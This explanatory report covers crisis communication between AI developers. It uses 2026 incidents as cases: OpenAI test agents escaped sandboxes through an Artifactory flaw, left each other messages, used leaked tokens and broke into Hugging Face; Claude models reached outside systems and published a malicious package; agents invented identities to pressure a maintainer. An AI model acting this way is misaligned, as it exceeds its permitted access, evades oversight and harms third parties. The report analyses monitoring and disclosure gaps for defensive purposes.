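# Direct crisis communication between AI developers and how far its signals can be trusted

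## What a direct channel is for, and which channels exist

A direct channel between AI developers is a prearranged way for named people at one company to reach named people at another without going through the press or a regulator. (A developer is any company or laboratory that trains or hosts advanced AI models, including hosting platforms such as Hugging Face as well as OpenAI or Anthropic.) Developers need a direct channel when one of them learns something that another must act on within hours. For example, an engineer reading logs may find that her company's model has been logging in with a competitor's passwords. She needs to reach the people who can change them, but she may not know whom to call, and it may be the middle of the night where they are. A hotline is a direct channel that the companies reserve for urgent matters, answer at all hours and test regularly.

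### Five kinds of crisis

In 2026 the most familiar reason to call has been a model operating inside another organisation's computers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists four cases, all reported by Anthropic, in which Claude models got into outside systems without authorisation after reaching the internet from test environments. Meta and OpenAI have also disclosed testing incidents. Some such events are control incidents, in which a highly capable AI agent takes significant action beyond its task or oversight limits without being directed to by its operator or an attacker. Usually neither the operator nor the affected company has all the information needed to stop the damage. The operator has the agent's logs and can switch it off, while the affected company knows which of its machines are behaving abnormally but often cannot tell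 whose agent is responsible, so either may need to call the other.

Whoever steals a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run the model without its owner's safeguards or monitoring, and the owner cannot recall the copy. A quick warning mostly helps other developers defend themselves, since intruders who got into one laboratory may be trying the same method on others. The useful part of the message is an indicator of compromise, a technical trace such as a leaked credential or a network address that a receiver can look for in its own records. It stops being useful once the intruders change their tools. Outsiders have little basis for judging how exposed a developer is. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on the promises that the White House began collecting in 2023, and eleven got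 zero for protecting weights. A zero means only that a company had not published sufficient evidence of protection, and some of the eleven hardly train models at all.

Developers also run much of the same software, including open-source libraries, drivers for the same chips, and tools for serving models to customers. When someone finds a serious vulnerability in it, a public warning would also alert attackers. Warning the most exposed companies privately allows some time to fix it first. The same is largely true of a jailbreak (an input that gets a model past its safeguards) that works on several companies' models.

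A developer may also need a direct channel to warn rivals about a newly found dangerous capability. Testers might discover, for example, that a model can help a novice past the hard step in making a pathogen, which nobody expected of a model like it. A rival may already have a model with the same ability and no test that would reveal it. A warning within days will often be soon enough, unless the rival is about to release its model. However, a description precise enough to let the rival test for the capability may also be precise enough to misuse.

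Unlike other messages between developers, a request to halt or slow work asks the recipient to change its conduct and may convey no new fact. Such requests matter because companies make their own restraint depend on everyone else's. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examines twelve companies' published policies for handling catastrophic risks. Several of those policies measure risk relative to competitors. Anthropic's allowed the company to consider lowering its required safeguards if competitors had nothing equivalent, and the third version of the policy dropped the promise to pause unilaterally. A developer that will stop only if others stop needs some way to ask them. But the request is hard to believe, since the company making it would benefit from a rival's pause, and competition law makes both sides nervous. According to Business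 Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*, Anthropic has proposed a limited government waiver that would let companies coordinate on safety without antitrust trouble. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, thinks the three companies can work together on safety without one.

### Sharing, reporting and responding

People who discuss such warnings tend to use three terms interchangeably. Information sharing is the voluntary, continuing exchange of safety and security findings. Incident reporting is formal notice to an authority of a defined event, usually required by law. Incident response is containing and repairing an incident while it unfolds. The Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry body, tries to distinguish them in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) by comparing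 their timing, direction and purpose. Its comparison doesn't include a hotline, so the last column below covers one using the same criteria.

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response | A hotline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Ongoing | After the incident, within a set period | In real time, once someone has identified an incident | Within hours, often before anyone knows the cause |
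| Direction | Among many parties | One way, typically from industry to an authority | Depends on the case | Between two developers, and either may call |
| Purpose | Collective learning and prevention | Awareness and oversight | Containment and repair | Containment at both companies |

A hotline is closest to incident response in every row, so the person who picks up has to be able to revoke a key or stop a training run, or to wake someone who can. A policy researcher who attends a monthly exchange of findings is probably the wrong person. The Forum observes that companies respond better when they have playbooks, tested escalation procedures and relationships with outside parties that predate the emergency. But the outside helpers it names are lawyers, forensic consultants, security contractors and government agencies, and it covers other developers only under the general heading of "affected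 parties".

The three terms do not fit every use of a direct channel. A warning about a dangerous capability may come before any incident, which makes it closer to information sharing, and a request to slow down does not fit well under any of the three. The boundary with reporting also needs care. The Forum warns that companies will share less if taking part in an exchange exposes them to reporting obligations, and that deadlines which assume a finished root-cause analysis produce premature and unreliable reports. A hotline call is meant to be made before that analysis is finished. If the first "we think this is ours" counts as a formal statement to a regulator, the caller will wait for lawyers to review it and lose the hours the call was meant to save.

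Receivers have to decide what a message gives them reason to believe. Authentication proves that a message comes from the person or organisation it names, and verification checks whether what it says is true. Suppose the head of security at another laboratory sends a cryptographically signed note saying that an attacker controls one of the receiver's service accounts and that it should be disabled immediately. The valid signature shows that she sent the note, but her team may have misread a log, or an intruder may have planted the evidence she is passing on in good faith. The receiver can check by looking at the account's recent activity. An anonymous tip containing a working password cannot be authenticated, but the receiver can verify within a minute that the password works.

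In signalling theory, a signal is anything a sender says or does from which a receiver draws a conclusion, whether or not the sender meant it. Taking a service offline without explanation is one example. Cheap talk is a message that the sender loses nothing by sending, whether it is true or false. An email asking other companies to switch off their models is cheap talk, even if it is perfectly authenticated. A costly signal is an act that would lose the sender too much to be worthwhile if its claim were false. A company sends one when it switches off its own best-selling model while asking others to switch off theirs.

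### The routes that exist today

Personal contact is probably the fastest route and the least dependable. Business Today reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, hinted at private conversations with other AI leaders. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI collaborating with Google and Anthropic to address AI safety*, an OpenAI spokesperson has described talks with Anthropic and Google that began after Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a standards body in July 2026. These conversations are about standards and are partly among chief executives, whose phone numbers an engineer on the night shift does not have. If only one employee has a contact's number, the company loses it when that employee leaves.

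Security teams' mailboxes are useful because anyone can report a flaw to them, but this also means a rival's urgent warning can land in a queue behind routine bug reports. It is hard to judge from outside how well companies maintain this route. As indirect evidence, Wang and colleagues gave eight of the 16 companies they scored zero on the commitment to encourage outsiders to report vulnerabilities through bounties and similar prizes.

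The Frontier Model Forum runs the most developed exchange among developers, under a voluntary agreement that its member firms signed in March 2025. The participants are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum reports that the first year led to concrete safety and security improvements at member firms, but it gives no examples. It hopes to bring in other companies. The exchange currently doesn't include xAI, any Chinese developer, or Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents broke into in July 2026.

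An information-sharing and analysis centre, or ISAC, is a body through which companies in one sector, such as banking or electricity, pool warnings about attacks. The American government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI ISAC under the Department of Homeland Security. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and specialists from industry, government and research what would do most for AI security, and "information and incident sharing" came second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness. That category covers threat intelligence, incident reports and security lessons across AI laboratories, industry and government, so its ranking does not show support for a hotline in particular. Playbooks for incident response, which are closer to a hotline, came third for cost-effectiveness. An AI ISAC would be better suited to a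 flaw in shared software, where many companies need the same warning, than to a delicate matter between two companies.

Governments can also relay a message. A developer might tell its national AI safety or security institute and ask the institute to alert the other company. This adds a step, and the warning may end up as a report instead of an alert. Diplomatic channels are still new. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 on a channel for AI incidents. The Independent Singapore's *AI incident reporting is one way for countries to strengthen safety cooperation* reports that on 28 October Prime Minister Lawrence Wong suggested a pilot programme for countries that want to share such information securely. His model was the way aviation learns from near misses, which is a slower process than raising an alarm.

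None of these is a hotline between developers. A single search of news coverage from August 2026 onwards found no announcement of a dedicated round-the-clock line. This is weak evidence that no line exists, because one search could have missed an announcement and companies have reasons to keep such a line quiet. Some circumstantial evidence also suggests that there is none. The Forum's account of its first year, from May 2026, mentions no emergency line. Two months earlier, *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the policy institute Chatham House, likened back-channels between decision-makers to the Cold War line between Moscow and Washington. It also urged companies to build emergency channels into industry associations and forums, which suggests that Wilkinson and colleagues knew of none already in place.

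New bodies may change this. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports, citing unnamed sources, that the three companies plan to start their own standards body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the six companies that signed the White House accord of 29 September also agreed to meet regularly on standards and best practices. Participants could exchange emergency contacts, and may already have done so, but the stated purpose of both efforts is to work on standards.

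### What companies had promised by 2025

Two assessments from 2025 give some idea of how far developers had committed themselves to sharing information with one another. In one, Wang and colleagues turned the White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, keeping the original wording, and looked for evidence that the companies had made public by the end of 2024. Nine of the 16 companies (56.3%) got the point for sharing information with other companies, but only two (12.5%), OpenAI and Anthropic, got it for sharing with governments. All 16 belonged to some forum for sharing information, but this full score depends on counting membership of the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, and the researchers were unsure whether its members exchange information about risks there. Seven companies (43.8%) belonged to a forum whose members did share such information, in most cases the Frontier Model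 Forum.

Stelling and colleagues graded the written commitments in companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria. One criterion is whether the framework commits the company to share information with industry peers and government bodies, with a single score for both. Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 scored 90%; Amazon 75%; Google DeepMind and Nvidia 50%; Meta, xAI and Cohere 25%; OpenAI, Microsoft and Naver 10%; and Magic 0%. Low scorers typically wrote that they "may" or "aim to" share information, or mentioned outsiders only as advisers.

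OpenAI satisfied all four sharing indicators in the White House study but scored 10% in Stelling and colleagues' study, because its framework mentions working with government and industry bodies without specifying what OpenAI would tell them. The results probably differ because the first study measures public evidence of action and the second measures specific written commitments. A company can do more or less than it promises, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge about their own scores. Companies also change their commitments. xAI's framework of February 2025 committed the company to notify law enforcement "immediately", but by August the wording was "we may notify".

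Even the highest-scoring commitments fall short of a promise to call a competitor urgently. Anthropic scored 90% for committing to notify the American government when a model needs stronger protections, and to share information about potential chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities of concern with bodies such as AI safety institutes and the Forum. G42 and Amazon come closer, with commitments to share threat intelligence with industry partners and other providers. None of the wording that earned those scores includes a deadline in hours.

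A call also needs a recipient who knows what to do with it, and the frameworks covered this even less thoroughly. Nvidia scored highest on incident escalation procedures, at 75%, with a commitment to regular safety drills. Anthropic, G42 and xAI scored 50%, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Naver and Cohere scored zero.

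## How warnings travelled between companies in 2026

The best-documented crisis between AI companies in 2026 happened without a hotline. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the internet and broke into the hosting platform Hugging Face. An agent is a model that works through a task on its own, using tools such as a command line. For a week afterwards, Hugging Face didn't know whose agents they were, and OpenAI didn't know that its agents had been there. The two companies worked it out on 20 July, largely by luck. OpenAI had found some Hugging Face credentials while investigating a problem in its own systems, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because an intruder had taken them.

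The most detailed account is the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August, which gives the times of many events to the minute. OpenAI had an obvious interest in how the events were presented, but it brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings. Two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, separately assessed the agents' behaviour. Hugging Face's own notice and reporting by Reuters provide a check on some of the dates.

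### What OpenAI's staff saw before the break-in

OpenAI gave agents in many of its tests access to Artifactory, a program that keeps copies of software packages so that machines cut off from the internet can still install them. In May, agents began leaving files in Artifactory as notes to one another. By 26 May, some had used a flaw in the program to reach the internet. Around the same time, an internal team noticed an agent using Artifactory as a message board and agents going online when the rules of their tests forbade it. The break-in at Hugging Face happened about 46 days later.

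The team's observation did not reach the leaders who later needed it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled a bigger problem on 5 July did not know about the message board or what the agents' communication meant.

By the end of May the agents had also started using other people's Hugging Face accounts. On 13 May one of them searched the site with a user's publicly exposed token (a string that works like a password). On 26 May agents used exposed tokens to create a repository and set up a relay to the internet. OpenAI has found no evidence that this activity is connected to the July break-in. It would still have been worth emailing Hugging Face, which could have cancelled the tokens and warned their owners. But OpenAI's description of what the team saw covers the message board and the internet access, not the tokens, so staff may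 not have known about them until the later investigation.

On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged a port sweep inside OpenAI's research systems. A port sweep is a systematic check of which services on a network will respond. Responders traced it to a run of ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. They saw that agents were using Artifactory to post messages to each other and to reach other machines. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

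As far as the responders could tell, nobody outside OpenAI needed a call that day. The missing message was internal. The team in May had seen agents getting online, and the responders in June had seen agents in a hacking test cooperating and moving through the network. Anyone who knew of both observations would have had good reason to halt the tests two weeks before the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* treats the two episodes as missed warnings, and OpenAI concedes in its report that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

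Late on 4 July the agents' activity overloaded Artifactory and it stopped working. The next day responders found an unauthorised user account and other evidence that somebody had taken administrator-level control, and they took the service offline. On 6 July, about a day after the discovery, OpenAI reported the vulnerability to JFrog, which makes Artifactory. The warning followed a familiar route, since security staff are used to reporting flaws to software makers and know roughly what to include and where to send it.

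They had no comparable habit of telling other developers that agents under test had taken over a server. Such a warning could have helped any company running Artifactory for its own agents. If OpenAI had sent one through the Frontier Model Forum's exchange, five other developers would have received it, but Hugging Face would not have.

According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI restarted its cyber tests on 7 July, believing it had fixed the problem, but agents were back on the internet by the next day.

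### Hugging Face finds an intruder it cannot name

Agents first extracted confidential settings from Hugging Face's production servers at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July, and the intrusion continued until Monday 13 July. Hugging Face's later reconstruction, quoted by the security writer Bruce Schneier in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), runs from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July. It starts earlier because it includes the stage in which the agents moved through other parties' systems to find somewhere to launch the attack.

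OpenAI could not have warned anyone during those days, because nobody there knew what was happening. Hugging Face detected and removed the intruder and began replacing its own credentials. Its staff then wanted to use AI to read through more than 17,000 recorded events, but the commercial models they tried first refused because the logs were full of real attack commands. A direct channel might have solved this problem. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reported that the models that refused were Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that it could run on its own machines, and finished in hours what it would have expected to take days.

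If Hugging Face had had a number to call at Anthropic, it could have asked for an exception for a named response team. This would have been an unusual crisis message, because Anthropic had nothing to do with the attack. OpenAI later gave Hugging Face access to its programme for vetted cyber defenders, but only after the two companies had discovered their connection.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an intrusion run from start to finish by an autonomous agent system. The company had informed law enforcement. It did not know which model was involved, and mentioned a jailbroken hosted model and an unrestricted open-weight model as possibilities. It did not raise the possibility that a developer's own test had escaped.

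Some of Hugging Face's description fits such a test rather well. The company wrote that the attacker seemed to be using software built for security research and had worked over a weekend from a swarm of short-lived sandboxes (isolated environments for running code). An OpenAI employee who remembered the June alert might have become suspicious on reading that. But the notice contained no indicators of compromise, so security teams at OpenAI and elsewhere had nothing to search for in their logs. It gave a general security email address for reports.

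Hugging Face's investigators found in the evidence the hostname of OpenAI's Artifactory server, which is the name other machines use to address it. According to OpenAI's report, Hugging Face mentioned this on 20 July, but the report does not give the date of the discovery. If Hugging Face had the hostname by 16 July, it could have asked OpenAI about it before publishing anything. The hostname did not prove that OpenAI was responsible, because an attacker could have broken into the server and routed traffic through it, but OpenAI would have needed to know in either case.

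### A question on 17 July and another on 20 July

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face quickly, on 17 July, but it did so as a customer, to find out whether the intruder had reached any of OpenAI's data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates this contact to 16 July. The programmer Simon Willison reconstructed that timeline from OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference in August. The technical report explicitly places the contact on the day after the notice, so 17 July is the better date.

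OpenAI's question was a sensible one for a customer to ask, and it was the best chance anyone had to solve the case early. If OpenAI had also asked which hostnames and accounts Hugging Face had seen, it could have checked its own records for them. The answer would have come back the same day if Hugging Face had found the Artifactory name by then. But a customer enquiry gives neither side much reason to discuss such details, because the person asking wants to know about data and the person replying may never have seen the forensic evidence.

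The July contact also seems to contradict a Reuters report of 24 July, which The Straits Times carried as *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. Thomas Wolf, Hugging Face's co-founder, and three other sources told Reuters that the companies first communicated about the hack on or around 20 July. An OpenAI spokeswoman complained of "several inaccuracies" in the report but did not identify any. Most likely, Wolf and the others meant the first conversation between people investigating the attack, and either did not count a customer's enquiry or never heard about it. In either case, both dates would be right. If they never heard about it, a message from OpenAI reached Hugging Face without reaching its leadership.

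News coverage made the dates even less clear. Reuters' sources said OpenAI recognised its role some time after the notice of 16 July. Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week* puts the realisation on 16 July itself, four days before the date in OpenAI's report.

On Sunday 19 July, at 12:03 UTC, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual activity around Artifactory. Reuters's sources knew that staff had found clues in the logs that weekend, but not that this alert had made them look. Responders linked the activity to ExploitGym and began stopping the active runs at 17:37, five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, agents gained access to 956 of OpenAI's own stored secrets. Nobody had yet connected the activity with Hugging Face.

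The two companies discovered the link between their separate investigations during routine cleanup. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders were reviewing files from an account on an outside storage service that the agents had used, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. They found Hugging Face credentials among the files and contacted Hugging Face so that it could revoke them. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them during its own response, and said that OpenAI's hostname and the same storage account had also turned up in its investigation.

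OpenAI informed Hugging Face of its agents' likely role that day and told the public on 21 July. In that first public statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally, and that Hugging Face was already containing the intrusion "when our teams connected". This was accurate about the alert of 19 July, but readers were unlikely to guess that OpenAI understood what it had found only after Hugging Face replied. On 29 July, Forlini still listed the date of OpenAI's realisation as unknown. The Black Hat talk made the date public a week later.

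### Where the time went

The intervals below follow from the dates in OpenAI's technical report and Hugging Face's notice.

| From | To | Interval | Who knew what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team sees message board and internet access, about 26 May | Break-in starts, 11 July | About 46 days | A team at OpenAI knew, but the leaders of the July response did not |
| Alert about the port sweep, 27 June | Break-in starts, 11 July | 14 days | On-call responders knew about the message board and let the run continue |
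| Break-in starts, 11 July | OpenAI's alert, 19 July | 8 days, 7 hours | OpenAI knew nothing of the break-in until Hugging Face's notice |
| Break-in ends, 13 July | Hugging Face's notice, 16 July | 3 days | Hugging Face knew about the attack but not who was behind it |
| Hugging Face's notice, 16 July | Companies recognise the link, 20 July | 4 days | Both knew about the attack and neither had identified the agents |
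| OpenAI's customer enquiry, 17 July | Companies recognise the link, 20 July | 3 days | Hugging Face may already have had OpenAI's hostname |
| OpenAI's alert, 19 July | OpenAI informs Hugging Face, 20 July | 12 to 36 hours | OpenAI thought at first that the problem was internal |
| OpenAI informs Hugging Face, 20 July | OpenAI's public statement, 21 July | 1 day | Both companies knew |

Journalists have tended to describe the delay as a week. Fortune (2026), for instance, wrote that OpenAI did not know until a week after the event, which is correct if counted from the end of the intrusion. The delay was nine days from the first theft of Hugging Face's secrets and about eight weeks from the first sighting of odd behaviour inside OpenAI.

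Most of the nine days passed before OpenAI's alert, when OpenAI had nothing to report. OpenAI told Hugging Face within a day of understanding what had happened, so a faster way to reach Hugging Face would have saved only a few hours. If Hugging Face had had a direct line to developers and used it to ask whether they recognised the evidence, that might have saved three or four days.

Those days would not have protected Hugging Face's servers, since the intrusion there was over by 13 July, but they could have mattered a good deal to OpenAI. Agents attacked OpenAI's internal network again between 13 and 19 July, and did not gain full control of a research cluster until 19 July. If an answer to the enquiry of 17 July had led OpenAI to stop its tests, the agents might never have got that far. Asking a competitor "is this yours?" may therefore help the competitor, even when the question sounds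 like an accusation.

OpenAI could have prevented the break-in altogether only by acting on what its own staff saw in May and June. It now believes that better monitoring would have been enough. According to the technical report, the system it has since installed to read agents' written reasoning would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That would have been ample time to stop a test and call Hugging Face about the tokens that agents had collected on 10 July. The claim is hard to assess because OpenAI built the system after it knew what to look for, and it acknowledged in its August post that it had used hindsight to improve its monitoring for this kind of behaviour. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and OpenAI's staff had investigated one on 27 June and let the test continue.

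### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's plan addresses that last difficulty most directly. Its monitoring is supposed to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of spotting worrying activity, and the most serious alerts page somebody at any hour. If the people on call cannot show conclusively within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This reverses the default on 27 June, when on-call staff could let the run continue unless they saw a reason to stop it. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reported that unresolved problems will pause the work automatically, but OpenAI says that people make the decision for now and that it is still working on infrastructure that would end a test if nobody answers the page.

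The plan is also meant to stop observations from getting lost between teams. OpenAI intends to define which behaviour staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents and attempts to get around another company's security. It will name the teams that must join a response and decide who may pause a test or isolate a system. These rules would have covered both the sighting in May and the alert in June.

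Warnings to other companies get much less attention in the plan, which lists "coordinating affected-party notifications where appropriate" as one of several decisions that need an owner. OpenAI aims to tell its own staff within half an hour, but the plan's passage on incident response sets no target for telling a company whose servers OpenAI's agents may have entered. It also doesn't explain how a message from such a company would reach the people on call, so another enquiry like the one of 17 July could go the same way.

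Hugging Face made a similar improvement. By the time it published its notice, it had changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. The intruder had used a weekend to spread through its systems, which suggests that weekend cover had been thinner. Two companies that can each reach their own engineers at weekends have most of what they need for a hotline, but they still need each other's contact details.

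### The other organisations that needed telling

Hugging Face was the main victim, but other organisations were also involved. In an update of 28 July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had used accounts on four services as part of the incident, and a few more accounts in other tests. Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) reported the update the same day. OpenAI promised to keep notifying the owners of the services directly. This is probably the only practical approach, because when an agent logs in with a leaked password, the developer may not know whose account it is and has to rely on the service to pass the warning on.

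One of these accounts ran on Modal, a company that rents out computing power. The agents had taken over an application that a Modal customer had left open, and used it as a base for the attack on Hugging Face. On 28 July, news coverage reported that Modal had confirmed the agents accessed its systems. Forlini noticed that Hugging Face edited its published report on 29 July to make clear that Modal's own infrastructure was intact, which was what Modal's other customers most needed to know. If Hugging Face had sent Modal a draft before publishing, Modal would probably have caught the ambiguity.

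OpenAI's statement of 21 July also worked as a warning to its competitors, whether or not OpenAI meant it as one. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs for similar incidents. IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) dates this review nine days after the disclosure of the Hugging Face incident, which gives 30 July if the count starts from OpenAI's statement. Anthropic found three incidents, spread over six runs (about one run in 23,500), in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the live systems of three organisations. In one incident, a model published a malicious software package that stayed online for roughly an hour and ran on fifteen computers belonging to people with no connection to the test.

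The earliest of the six runs took place in April, 91 to 120 days before the review found it. Anthropic seems not to have known about it for almost all of that time. A hotline could not have shortened the delay, because nobody knew of anything to report. OpenAI's public admission of its own failure did shorten it. OpenAI made that admission within a day of recognising the failure, and it is hard to see how a confidential notice would have done much better. This weakens the case for using the episode to argue that developers should tell each other about such failures privately and early, so that everyone can search their records before the next incident. The choice between private and public disclosure has other consequences, discussed later.

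The Anthropic incidents also involved a third kind of participant, an outside evaluation company that owned the environment where the tests ran. The prompts described Claude's environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic attributed this to a misunderstanding with the evaluator. In such a case, the developer has the model, the evaluator has the environment, and the victim has the damaged system. A contact list of only developers would leave out the evaluator, whose staff could have stopped the tests.

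Sometimes a government runs the tests. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute reported unsanctioned behaviour by AI agents during its own cyber tests, in which it had deliberately allowed internet access. An agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 15 of the 17 unsanctioned actions, and one running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to put pressure on the maintainer, who recognised the deception and refused. Because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was running these tests, a maintainer who had traced the code to a Claude model and called Anthropic would have reached a company that didn't have the logs.

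In all these cases, the slow part seems to have been discovering the problem. An episode that came to light in September, in which OpenAI's agents had targeted a wiki, looks different. OpenAI confirmed it only after Reuters had reported it. According to Fortune (2026), unnamed OpenAI employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied only that its lawyers had pressured employees, and its public statement did not cover what the company had known or when. If the employees are right, neither better monitoring nor a hotline would have made a difference, because the people who knew did not feel free to speak.

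A single figure for delay can therefore mislead. How long a company takes to discover an incident reflects how well it monitors its own systems, while how long it then takes to warn others reflects its willingness to speak and whether it knows whom to call. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI took nine days to tell the victim, but less than one of those days came after it recognised its role. In the wiki case, nearly all of the delay may have come after discovery.

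### Seventy days to a public disclosure

The largest collection of such delays so far, which doesn't separate them, is a ledger kept by the AI security company Manifold Security. It covers publicly reported incidents in which agents took harmful actions that their operators had not intended. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reported that the ledger held 59 incidents as of 30 October, dating from July 2025 to September 2026. The median time from the first action to disclosure was 70 days.

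The number measures how long the public waited for a published account. The ledger would record 70 days for a company that warned the victim privately within an hour and published an account ten weeks later, the same as for one that told nobody until then. The number therefore doesn't show how quickly developers warn each other, and there doesn't seem to be a comparable collection of private warnings.

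The figure also depends heavily on what counts as the first action. OpenAI went public 10 days after the break-in on 11 July, but 74 days after the earliest relevant activity, which CyberScoop dates to 8 May, when an agent first tried to misuse Artifactory. Either starting point is defensible, and IT Brew's article does not explain how Manifold chooses between them.

The true delays may be longer, because the ledger can include only disclosed incidents. It omits those that companies are still withholding or have not discovered, which probably have longer delays. However, Manifold works in AI security and stands to gain if disclosure looks slow and patchy.

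Only 24% of the disclosures in the ledger gave the root cause in full, and 12% named the exact model and version. Another developer would often be unable to tell from them whether its own systems had the same weakness. Hugging Face's notice of 16 July also lacked such details, but only because the company did not yet know them. Jack Nelson, the security chief at the software company Ivanti, told IT Brew that protecting customers may often mean contacting the people who use the software before making a problem public. That earlier message could include technical details that a company is reluctant to publish. In July, the useful details would have been a hostname and the name of a storage account.

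## Agreeing in advance what may be shared

An engineer who gets a call from a rival developer at three in the morning has to decide quickly what she is allowed to say. She may want to confirm that a hostname belongs to her company, or forward the warning to the contractor that runs its tests. If nobody has settled these questions beforehand, she will wake a lawyer who is seeing the problem for the first time and will probably tell her to say nothing until morning.

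Lawyers' caution already seems to limit contact between developers. Just Security reports that employees of some leading developers, speaking off the record, often blame the lack of collaboration on in-house lawyers' worries about antitrust law. This evidence is second-hand, and antitrust law may be a convenient excuse for a company that doesn't want to cooperate. Cybersecurity provides a better test, because a US law protecting companies that share threat data lapsed in 2025. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, found that sharing continued but slowed, and that companies consulted lawyers more often before sharing anything. The accounts come from industry groups, some of which want the law renewed, but they describe the kind of delay that a crisis line has to avoid.

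### What the Frontier Model Forum's members agreed

The closest thing developers have to settled terms is the March 2025 agreement between the six members of the Frontier Model Forum. It covers three categories of information:

- Vulnerabilities and exploitable flaws that may compromise a frontier model's safety, security or intended functioning, such as jailbreaks or poisoned training data.
- Threats of unauthorised access to frontier models or manipulation of them, including likely attackers, their methods and technical indicators.
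- Capabilities of concern, meaning those that could cause large-scale harm to society. The examples are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, offensive hacking, and model autonomy.

A company that receives such information may use it for nine purposes. Four are improving its threat detection, safeguards, monitoring and incident response plans. Another four are designing evaluations, doing safety research, writing internal safety policies, and finding and fixing flaws in its own systems. The company may also use the information to change how it develops models, for instance by generating synthetic data to close a known safety gap. Most of the nine are explicitly restricted to safety and security, so a company couldn't use a rival's warning about a dangerous capability to build a more capable product.

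The Forum itself reports first-year improvements and some practical resources against misuse. Without examples or a count of messages, outsiders cannot tell whether members exchanged urgent warnings or mostly research findings. The Forum has built legal and technical arrangements to protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law, but Felstead (2025) points out in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that very few details of how the exchange works are public.

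The published terms fit some of the five kinds of crisis much better than others.

| Crisis | Covered? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A model operating inside another organisation's systems | Partly | Autonomy and hacking ability are capabilities of concern, but the threats category is about attacks on AI models, not attacks by them |
| Stolen weights | Yes | Unauthorised access to models is the core of the threats category |
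| A flaw in shared software | Sometimes | A jailbreak qualifies, but a flaw in a package server qualifies only if it endangers a model |
| A newly found dangerous capability | Yes | Recipients may use the finding to design their own tests |
| A request to halt or slow work | No | A request for restraint fits none of the three categories or nine uses |

The first row is the most worrying, since that is what happened in July at Hugging Face, which was not a member. OpenAI could have told the other members that its models were capable of such an attack, but it is less clear that the agreement covers sharing the hostname and stolen credentials from a particular break-in. The permitted use called "incident response" is also narrower than its name. It lets companies strengthen their response plans by identifying procedures and countermeasures "in advance", but does not explicitly cover containing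 an incident that is already under way. Sympathetic lawyers could probably read the other categories broadly enough to allow it, but they would have to do so during the emergency.

### Warning a competitor and agreeing with it

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the basic American antitrust statute, forbids agreements between companies that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits for competition against their harms. A few kinds are illegal "per se", meaning that courts condemn them without weighing the benefits. Agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up markets or restrict output usually fall into this group.

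Telling a competitor about a flaw doesn't restrict anyone's output, because the competitor is free to ignore the message. American antitrust agencies took a similar view of cybersecurity in 2014. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that their joint policy statement considered properly designed sharing of technical threat information unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The statement covered information such as indicators, threat signatures and defensive measures, not prices, costs, customers or strategic plans. It does not necessarily settle how far competitors may coordinate on the pace of development, capabilities or release dates.

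A warning about a dangerous capability is harder to clear for sharing than a warning about a leaked password. The sender may have found the capability in an unreleased model, so describing it reveals something about a future product and perhaps that its launch will be delayed. Felstead notes that exchanging release dates or pricing plans can weaken competition even without a formal agreement. The sender can avoid much of the problem by describing the hazard and the test that exposed it, and leaving out the launch schedule.

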